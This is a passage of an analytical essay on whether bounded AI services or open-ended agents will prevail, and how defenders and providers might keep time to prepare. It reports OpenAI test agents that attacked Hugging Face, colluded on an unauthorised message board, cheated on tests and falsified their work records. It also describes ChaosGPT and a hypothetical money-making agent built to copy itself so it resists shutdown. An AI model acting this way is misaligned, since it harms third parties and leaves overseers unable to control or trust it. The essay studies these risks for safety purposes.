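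The analogy is limited because laws, auditors and competitors constrain companies, and employees can refuse to do something terrible. An AI agent might face fewer of these constraints. McCluskey himself would not want AI of roughly human ability to choose a money-making scheme for him, because it probably could not tell a scheme that would fail with limited damage from one that would collapse as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did in 1998. He admits he would probably have chosen a dangerous scheme when he was less experienced. The people who still ask for such agents may therefore be mostly novices.

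He also suggests a safer substitute for an open-ended trading agent. People and AI could do all the learning and make the strategic decisions together beforehand, and the deployed system would only react to patterns in numbers. He expects this would usually bring the same benefits. He guesses that human-level services would arrive between months and a decade before human-level AI with broad goals, assuming that the leading developers are fairly responsible. That range is too wide to settle the dispute between Drexler and his critics, who disagree about whether the gap will be closer to months or to a decade.

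### What people use agents for

By the end of 2025, companies were selling many agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used general-purpose ones. Companies advertised all 30 for tasks that have an end point. Of these, 12 were for research and summarising information, 11 were for automating office work such as sales and support, and 7 were for operating websites, for example to fill in forms or make bookings.

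To be included, an agent had to be able to pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money". In practice, the researchers counted an agent as meeting this criterion if it could reliably use tools three times without help and accept an instruction that did not spell out each step. An agent that booked a restaurant table could qualify, so the growing number of such products is not evidence of demand for open-ended goals.

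Staufer and colleagues graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business customers often designed their agents step by step and then left them running at levels 3 to 5, so that each new email or database change started a job with no person involved. Such an agent may run for years because emails keep arriving, but each job is small. The work becomes open-ended if the owner asks for as many sales as possible instead of a reply to each customer. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four agents that worked autonomously.

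Data from the laboratories show that most people still give their agents little independence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1 per cent of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. Among customers who connected their own software to Anthropic's models, about 73 per cent of tool uses appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

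People give up manual approval as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns rather than 5, so many of them seem to have switched from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67 per cent of tool uses) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent). This is roughly what Branwen would predict, since approving every step takes the most effort when there are many steps.

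People have kept more control over what the agents are for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Drexler hoped for this kind of division. However, the figures exclude sessions that ran without a user in the conversation, where an agent is most likely to be working unwatched. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

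People at OpenAI, where agents are easiest to get, use them far more than people elsewhere. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, the company's agent for programming and other computer work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). Weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. But fewer than 1 per cent of active individual customers had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3 per cent of customers on business accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI. The median OpenAI employee ran agents for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile ran them for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

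The jobs are also getting longer. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by May 25.6 per cent of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times, so they are rough.

Use inside OpenAI has kept rising since then. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August. The October figure was $2,400, so use doubled twice in about two months, which fits the monthly doubling that Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day.

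OpenAI's staff are unusual users because they know the models well and, as Johnston and colleagues point out, have no limit on how much they use. But they could have kept using ChatGPT, which is closer to Drexler's idea of a service, and by June Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the text the two products generated for them. This figure overstates the change because long agent runs produce a lot of text, though it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose interest in agents once they have good services. They want agents that finish long jobs without help. Drexler can accept this, because he regards today's agentic products as systems that do bounded tasks, and the data mostly support that view.

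### Goals with no end

There is much less evidence about open-ended goals. Anthropic's February study found a group of tool uses in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. These uses averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk on a ten-point scale. An agent told to keep trading for profit is close to the money-maximiser that Drexler worried about, although the owners may have limited their agents' spending or running time.

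Statistics of this kind are poor at detecting the clients who matter most to the objection. Anthropic sampled just under a million tool uses. If one in 200,000 came from an agent with a dangerous open-ended goal, the sample would contain only about five such uses. The study also leaves out any group with too few tool uses or customers, and a person who runs an open-weight model at home would not appear in any laboratory's figures. The data are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to thousands of such clients.

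At least one person has deliberately asked for a harmful agent. In April 2023, within weeks of AutoGPT's release, an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT, gave it goals that included destroying humanity and gaining power, and let it run without approving each step. The program searched the web for very destructive weapons, saved notes about the Soviet hydrogen bomb Tsar Bomba, and posted threats on Twitter, which later suspended the account. It also tried to enlist another AI agent, which refused.

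ChaosGPT read about a hydrogen bomb but achieved nothing, because its model could not carry out a long plan and it had little to work with besides a search engine, some files and a Twitter account. The owner published videos of the attempt and may have wanted an audience more than a catastrophe, but a capable agent with the same instructions could be dangerous whatever its owner wanted. Better models are more able to carry out long plans, and agents have more to work with now that people give ones such as OpenClaw their passwords and let them run other programs. In this case, the part of *W* in the earlier arithmetic spent waiting for a client was only a few weeks.

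### Whether a bounded task keeps an agent bounded

Most clients may never ask for an open-ended agent. The agents they do ask for are safe only if, as Drexler argues, a task with an end also limits what the agent does to complete it.

A related disagreement came up in a 2023 discussion of how well Drexler's model had aged. One participant argued that AI was moving toward a single unified system, since a few laboratories supplied a few large models and every copy of ChatGPT had the same values and memories. Another answered that GPT-4 was just a bounded service, and that nobody had yet observed groups of copies coordinating.

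In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Each agent had one task from a set called ExploitGym, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents began to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to take part in an attack, over several days, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

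METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary at most. Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had impossible tasks and could pass only by cheating. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to collect information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

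Each agent needed only a passing score, and none had an open-ended goal. They nevertheless acquired allies, access to other people's computers and ways of hiding what they had done, though nobody had asked them to. This is much what Bostrom, in his argument about convergent instrumental goals, predicted for agents with far larger aims. Giving a goal a finishing point doesn't limit the means an agent uses to reach it, and extra resources are useful for any difficult task. Drexler could fairly reply that a service by his definition also has bounded resources, and that these agents had escaped their bounds. But in that case safety comes from enforcing the bounds, because giving the agent a modest task is not enough.

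Some of the evidence supports Drexler. The motive METR identified was limited to passing the test, and the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 were a small minority, although many of the others may never have come across the message board. This is only one incident, and the counts are approximate. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, said those agents were often unreliable, and noted that its data missed a small part of the activity.

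The incident partly supports the prediction about unified systems. Several hundred agents divided up the work and gave each other assignments, so for a few days they behaved rather like one large project. But they did not all run on the same model, and they had a practical reason to cooperate, since a general way to fool the scoring program would have helped them all. Agents with unrelated or opposed tasks might have much less reason to work together.

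### Finding out how many people want one

Laboratories could learn more about demand by classifying agents by their instructions as well as by how long they run. They could record whether the instruction has an end point, whether the owner set a limit on money or time, and when a person last looked at the work. They would also need to report the number of open-ended agents as well as their share, because the number can rise while the share falls if the number of users grows quickly enough.

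A laboratory could also run a pricing experiment. It would offer similar business customers two versions of the same agent under the same legal and spending limits. One would stop each week for a person to approve its plans, and the other would continue until somebody turned it off. By varying the prices, the laboratory could measure how much customers will pay to avoid the weekly approval. If they would pay almost nothing, even as the models improve, Drexler would be right about ordinary businesses. If they would pay more with each new model, that would support Branwen's view and suggest that the demand for bounded agents is temporary.

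Neither measurement would find the next owner of a ChaosGPT, who is unlikely to answer a survey and may use an open-weight model. But they would show whether large companies, which have far more computing power, also want open-ended agents. Researchers should also give each new model difficult and impossible tasks with a clear end, in a properly sealed environment, and count how often it goes beyond its instructions. Customers order millions of bounded jobs, so if even one in 100,000 led to behaviour like that in the ExploitGym tests, dangerous behaviour would be fairly common even if no client asked for it.

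## Whether defenders would have time to prepare

If a client can assemble an agent within days, and some client is always willing to, defenders' time to prepare ends roughly when such a client gets a model that is strong enough and that nobody can stop them from using. Nobody can stop a client from using an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it privately. Researchers now measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. What defenders could get done in the time they have depends partly on which services arrive first.

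### Which services arrive first

In a comment on *Comments on CAIS*, Wei Dai argued that the order in which services arrive is a major problem for predicting whether a world of services would be safe, and that Drexler's report doesn't analyse it. Dai suspected that the order would be unfavourable, with many services that increase risk likely to come earlier because they only have to solve technical problems. Many services that reduce risk, especially any that would protect people from flaws in their own judgment, seem to need high-level general reasoning. He added elsewhere that it would be hard to limit access to the simpler services while everyone waited for the protective ones.

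Ngo had ended his post by recommending work to make services more competitive with agents, but he accepted Dai's point and withdrew those sentences. Dai himself was unsure of the order. Working out how services depend on one another seemed so difficult to him that he expected any prediction to have very wide error bars until very late.

Some results from October 2026 fit his guess fairly well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. The closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, but fell short on jobs that needed broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined jobs. Yet in the same month Epoch AI showed that one of those open-weight models could build working attacks on a web browser, so a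 model can evidently be useful to attackers before it is much use for research.

But a good deal of defence is also narrow technical work. A model that can find a hole in a program can help the program's owner find the same hole, and often repair it. For this kind of work, the order in which services arrive hardly matters, because attackers and defenders need the same one. It matters more who gets it first, and defenders usually do. Large software companies can pay for the newest models, and AI developers can give them access before anyone else. These companies also have their programs' full source code and the right to change it. Dai's argument applies better to the rest of defence, such as deciding which of a hospital's machines to disconnect for repairs, or persuading a board to pay for new ones.

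### How long a lead lasts

The newest estimate of the lead is also one of the shortest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between each major open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 4 November and matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in 2025. Amazon's Ergo, released this December, trailed by 175 days.

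The lag also depends on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93 simply because a month had passed. Defenders need the release-day lag to know how long an ability will stay out of public hands. The larger number measures how old the best downloadable ability was on 3 December.

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. At that lag, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. Tests whose questions are public may make open-weight models look more capable than they are, since the questions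 can end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

For hacking, the lag seems to be somewhat longer than Raschka's general figure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short security problems and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, trailed closed models by four months on the short problems. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The closed models' lead had shrunk, since open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

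These simulated networks have no staff trying to remove the intruder. AISI says its set-up probably slightly underestimates what the open-weight models can do. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, though well below the strongest closed American models.

Someone who can download a model may still be unable to afford to run it. Estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper vary widely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from this work, in which the cost of answering a hard science question at a fixed standard fell from about 30 cents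 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. It counted the extra text that newer models write while reasoning, which makes an answer more expensive even when each word is cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall of about 40 per cent a year in price per token (the unit of text for which developers charge), with no fall at all from January to July 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman's follows only the cheapest option at each level. An attacker will presumably look for the cheapest option, so Roodman's method is more relevant here. None of these estimates is specifically about hacking.

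Suppose a closed model first becomes able to do a certain hacking job on 1 January, at a cost of $15.17. AISI paid that much per task for Claude Opus 4.6 on problems that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time. If downloadable models lag by four to seven months, one becomes able to do the same job between the start of May and the start of August, unless its developer has removed that ability. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days, this would happen in early March. The cost on the following 1 January depends on which estimate of prices is right.

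| Yearly fall in price | Cost of the job a year later | Jobs that $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15.17 | 660 |
| 40 per cent | $9.10 | 1,100 |
| 5-fold | $3.03 | 3,300 |
| 10-fold | $1.52 | 6,600 |
| 13-fold | $1.17 | 8,600 |

The row for 40 per cent applies a price per token to a whole job, so it is accurate only if the job takes the same number of tokens a year later. AISI's costs support the faster estimates. Four months after Opus 4.6 came out, GLM-5.2 did the $15.17 jobs for $6.12. If that pace continued for a year, the price would fall about 15-fold. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an even cheaper model, did jobs for $0.28 that had cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5. These comparisons use the developers' advertised prices and cover only the easier problems, which both models in each pair always solved.

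Low cost matters most to attackers who try the same thing on thousands of targets and need only a few successes, so the high initial cost of a new ability gives defenders extra time on top of the lag. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the newest models becomes three to 18 times as expensive each year, which means that at first mainly wealthy organisations can afford a new ability. Tabarrok thinks falling prices make open-weight models less of a threat than they appear, because the best closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability. This argument holds for a software company with a security team, but cheaper models do little for an organisation that doesn't use AI for defence.

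### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use such a lead in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain much of the world's software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others. Anthropic warned that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe".

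The first flaws repaired included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic said at the time that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. Finding flaws had suddenly become easy, but someone still had to confirm each one, write a repair that broke nothing else, and release it.

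The exclusive lead was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later, and sold access to it. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Mantell and Stewart report that Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch AI's index of such abilities and GPT-5.5 scores 162. Z.ai's next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores 160. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates GLM-5.3 to August, four to five months after the Glasswing announcement. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may mean nothing.

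In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. This seems longer because it is measured to October instead of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were released. GLM-5.3's score falls between those of closed models from March and April, which were only three to six months old in August. Defenders had until that release to repair software before the ability spread.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said in April that a model like Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos for download in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed.

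A run of serious security disclosures, including flaws in the software-development platform GitLab, followed within weeks of Lambert's post, and people began to call it Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software. He reads the strain on the teams that respond to attacks as the system working. A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because it includes flaws that defenders found before anyone used them.

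Repairing a flaw can also help attackers. The Firefox browser's code is public, so a repair appears there before users receive the update, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. In one, the attacker could copy files from a person's computer if that person simply visited a website. Lambert points out that an attacker still has to get people to visit the site. But the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it used to be fairly safe because few people had the skill to exploit it, and $1,000 is not much of an obstacle.

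CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that by November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed models. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

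So far, this favours Drexler over his critics. It suggests that defences good enough for the attacks of 2026 already exist and do not need a superhuman designer, but that many organisations still hadn't adopted them months after everyone had been warned. Nor is "nearly all" much comfort if the number of attacks keeps growing. If good practice stops 99 per cent of attempts, an organisation that faces 1,000 a year suffers ten break-ins, and one that faces 10,000 suffers a hundred. The centre also could not count attacks that nobody had noticed, which are probably the more skilful ones.

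Open-weight models have helped defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about the organisations they have in mind, since Hugging Face has many engineers who can deploy a new model during an emergency.

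### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed a general version of this strategy a year before Glasswing. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she observes that a new ability first appears in a few expensive models and then spreads as costs fall and other developers catch up. She calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. Trying to stop the spread would require increasingly intrusive control over computing, so she would rather use this limited time to make society harder to harm. AISI similarly describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders.

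Drexler's four steps also begin with defenders getting strong AI first, but he assumes one long period in which nobody dangerous has comparable AI. Toner's buffers are short, and a new one begins with each new AI ability. Criminals and hostile states are active throughout, using the abilities that have already spread. Defenders are a few months ahead of them, whereas Drexler wanted an overwhelming advantage.

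Several short delays before new abilities spread do not give defenders the same time to prepare as one long delay. Let *L* be the lag before an ability spreads to attackers and *T* the time it takes to build and deploy a defence against it. Attackers always have the abilities that the best models had *L* months ago. If defenders start work on each ability when it first appears, their current defences suit the abilities of *T* months ago. They stay ahead indefinitely if *T* is shorter than *L*. If *L* is six months and *T* is 24, they remain 18 months behind, no matter how many years this continues.

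They can improve this by starting early. If people see an ability coming *A* months before any model has it, the condition becomes

*T* ≤ *L* + *A*

and *A* can be much larger than *L*. Nobody needed to wait for Mythos to know that AI would become good at finding software flaws, since AISI had been tracking the trend since 2023. Defenders can also look for protections that do not depend on how capable the attacker is. Mathematical proofs of security, like those for the seL4 kernel, are as good against next year's model as against this year's.

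*L* is zero for anyone who buys access to the best closed model. That customer can run the model in a loop on the day it goes on sale, so defenders have only as much time as the provider's restrictions give them. The lag helps only against people whom providers succeed in keeping out, and the resold access that the British centre described shows that some people get around the restrictions.

Glasswing could test fairly directly whether such a buffer is long enough. Anthropic and its partners know which flaws Mythos Preview found and when. Researchers could estimate what share of the affected machines were running repaired software on the day in August when GLM-5.3 became publicly available to download, then check how many of the remaining flaws that model can find and exploit. If 95 per cent of the machines were running repaired software by then, four or five months is a useful period, at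 least for software. If only 30 per cent were, defenders lost most of the benefit of finding the flaws first. Researchers would need to repeat the count for several generations of models, because decades of accumulated flaws may make the first round unusually hard.

Researchers could also use AISI's simulated networks to test whether a lead of a few months in AI ability decides the outcome, or whether old machines that defenders can't change do. They could add a defending team with the newest closed model and give the attackers the best open-weight one. In some trials the defenders would have less money, and in others they would be banned from changing certain old machines. This would be a small version of Drexler's design contests.

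### Which defences fit into a few months

How quickly defenders can respond depends on more than the AI. In a hypothetical case, it might take 60 days to find a flaw, 30 to write and check the repair, 30 more until the next scheduled release, and another 180 until a hospital installs it.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 60 | 1 |
| Write and check the repair | 30 | 3 |
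| Wait for the next release | 30 | 30 |
| Install the update | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 300 | 214 |

AI removes nearly all the technical work, but the hospital is still exposed for seven months. Branwen described the same effect for human approvals, but here it hurts the defender. An attacker who learns of the flaw from the published repair on day 34 has until day 214 to use it. In a browser that updates itself within a week of release, the same repair would reach users by about day 41.

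A few months are therefore enough for software that one organisation controls and can update automatically, such as browsers, phones and large cloud services. They are also enough for much of what security agencies recommend, including requiring a second proof of identity at login, taking unnecessary systems off the internet and keeping backups where an intruder can't reach them. These measures depend more on a decision and some staff time than on new technology. They would hamper autonomous agents as well as human criminals, since both exploit the same weaknesses.

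Other defences can't be ready in that time unless people have begun them long before. A factory may run on control equipment that its owner expected to keep for 20 years. Replacing large systems with mathematically proven software is slow even when AI helps write the proofs, because the owners have to specify what the old system was supposed to do and test that the new one does it. Drexler's physical measures are slower still, because monitoring what dangerous actors could build and manufacturing enough equipment to stop them requires sites, supply chains and the consent of governments that may not trust one another. These measures also need the broad judgment that Dai expected to arrive late, and at present people have to supply most of it.

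This complicates the timing of Drexler's late pivot to defence, because only the planning would happen early. With a lag of months, having a plan would be enough to repair browsers in time, but a factory would need to have ordered its new control equipment years earlier.

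## Limits that the providers of AI services can set

Providers of AI services could give defenders more time by declining to build a dangerous agent, or by keeping the ability to stop it. In the earlier arithmetic, either would lengthen *W*, the remaining work and waiting between strong services and the first dangerous agent. The added time depends on what the provider can see of the customer's project and what it gives the customer at the end.

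An agent built around a model that runs on the provider's computers has to call the provider at every step of its loop, so the provider can check what the agent is doing and cut it off at any time. But a customer who orders a new model and receives its weights (its trained parameters) no longer needs the provider. Separating a development service from its product, as Drexler does, therefore also lets a customer use the product outside the provider's control.

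### Two requests for an agent

Agents are a large part of a provider's business, so it can't simply refuse to build them. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) mentions that the company's models power many of the world's leading coding agents. The provider therefore has to tell an acceptable agent from a dangerous one, often before either has done anything. Suppose a development service receives these two requests.

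> Build an agent to run the advertising for our online shop until 31 March. It can write advertisements, change our bids and spend up to £5,000. It must ask our marketing manager before it buys anything else. Any of our staff can stop it. It should not change its own program.

> Build an agent to make as much money as possible, starting with this account. It can go into any business and should keep going indefinitely without asking me. It should spend its earnings on more computing power, improve its own program, and keep copies running elsewhere in case somebody tries to shut it down.

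The provider should accept the first and refuse the second.

| Feature | Advertising agent | Money-making agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Advertise one shop's products | As much money as possible |
| Duration | Until 31 March | No end |
| Resources | Up to £5,000 | Everything it earns |
| Permissions | One kind of work, with approval for other purchases | Any business, without approval |
| Changes to its own program | Not allowed | Encouraged |
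| Shutdown | Any member of staff can stop it | Copies keep running |

*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic: pursuing more complex or longer-term goals, working in a more complicated environment, making and adapting its own plans, and acting directly instead of advising a person. Both agents here would plan for themselves and act directly on the open internet. They differ most in their goals, so a provider that refused everything above a certain level of agency might well turn away the shop too. The last four rows of the table are mainly about control, and a provider would have to ask about them separately.

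Both agents could use the same model, loop, tools and memory. The goal is one line of the program shown earlier, and an end date and a budget would add perhaps two more. A customer could order the advertising agent and then change those lines.

Most features in the right-hand column also have legitimate uses. A spam filter runs indefinitely, an investment fund seeks as much profit as its risk limits allow, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research agent, edits its own code. The exception is resisting shutdown. Businesses keep backup copies in case a server fails, but they want to be able to switch those off too. A provider could therefore refuse to build agents that evade their owners or the authorities without losing many honest customers. However, a dishonest customer can leave the evasion out of the request or split a project into requests that each look harmless.

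### What the providers' rules cover

Providers can prohibit certain uses of their services and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits anything to its products. It bars many harmful activities, such as unauthorised hacking, weapons development and fraud, but it does not ban building autonomous or self-improving systems as such. Customers are responsible for making sure that the agents they build follow the same rules, including when those agents use browsers and other tools.

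A companion page, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, gives examples of forbidden uses, including mass surveillance, flooding emergency services with spam and breaking into other people's accounts. The examples are all harmful acts, and none concerns how long an agent runs, whether its goal has an end or whether it can rewrite its own program. The customer who wants as much money as possible might therefore break no rule until the agent commits fraud or does something else on the list. Such rules are reasonable for an agent that people can still stop, because they leave harmless experiments alone, but they work badly if the agent has copied itself to other companies' computers before anybody notices the fraud.

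Anthropic's rule against using Claude's output to train another AI model without permission could hinder such a customer more directly. The rule protects Anthropic's business, but it also obstructs someone who wants to transfer Claude's abilities into a model that Anthropic can't switch off. OpenAI and Google have similar terms against using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's rule does not obviously cover a customer who has Claude write a training program and then runs it on public data, which is roughly what one of the agents in PostTrainBench did.

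Self-improvement appears more prominently in the companies' safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their own models acquire dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and hacking. OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model that could fully automate AI research until it had specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research, and also addresses models that might interfere with their operators' control. Microsoft tracks advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research and development, under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

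These frameworks deal with what a model *could* do. They can lead a company to guard a model's weights more closely or delay its release, but they offer little guidance on which customers' agents to refuse.

They also leave the companies free, below those thresholds, to build systems for themselves that the companies might refuse to sell. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, as saying that performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement and that his company is pursuing it too. If providers stopped customers from ordering self-improving systems, the people with the best development services and the most computing power could still order them.

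### Refusals, identity checks and monitoring

The model itself can refuse a request. Developers train it to do so during post-training with examples of requests to decline, and they often add separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic uses such programs to block or limit some outputs in real time. A well-trained model would probably refuse the money-making request if the customer wrote it as frankly as in the example. But if someone asks only for a program that calls a model repeatedly and saves the results, the model should help, because nearly everyone who asks for that has an ordinary purpose.

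Not every developer succeeds in teaching its model to refuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, it helped develop attacks on software and carry out hacking operations without objecting.

Identity checks give the provider information about the customer that a model can't get from the request. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which customers with a legitimate need can apply for looser safeguards. Project Glasswing was stricter and gave access only to chosen organisations. This approach suits hacking and biology fairly well because the provider can ask for evidence of a relevant job. Building agents is much more common, so a similar programme would have to vet a great many ordinary software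 companies.

A provider could limit identity checks to customers who want to run an agent for months without approvals or to run thousands of copies at once. There are far fewer of these customers, and many are presumably companies that already have a contract with the provider. But an identity check doesn't show what a customer will do with the agents. It also fails when somebody buys access from an unauthorised reseller, as some of the attackers described by the British cyber agency did.

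Monitoring can catch dangerous projects that a provider would miss by judging each request separately, because the provider sees a customer's requests over several weeks and then sees the agent at work. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn customers, slow their access, suspend them or close their accounts. The main difficulty is that dangerous projects are rare. In an invented example, customers start a million agent projects in a month, and ten are dangerous. An automatic monitor that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would flag nine dangerous projects and about 5,000 harmless ones.

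| | Projects | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 5,000 |

Only about one flagged project in 560 is dangerous. If a person spends 20 minutes on each flagged project, the provider needs ten or eleven full-time reviewers. A large laboratory can easily afford that, so cost is a poor reason not to monitor. Deciding what the reviewers should look for is harder, because an advertising agent and the early stages of a money-making agent may leave similar records. Reviewers also see only what happens on their own company's service. The attacker who broke into 600 firewall devices used several commercial AI services, so each provider could observe only part of the activity.

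### Limits built into the agent

Instead of refusing, a provider could build the agent with limits on its time and budget, no ability to change its own program, and a reliable way to shut it down. Microsoft proposed something close to this shutdown requirement for its own models in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Its models would have to accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

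Microsoft had not yet used its draft code of conduct in training. The company was asking for comments on it (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*). The code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It fits Microsoft AI's earlier statement that it wanted carefully limited systems and not "an unbounded and unlimited entity".

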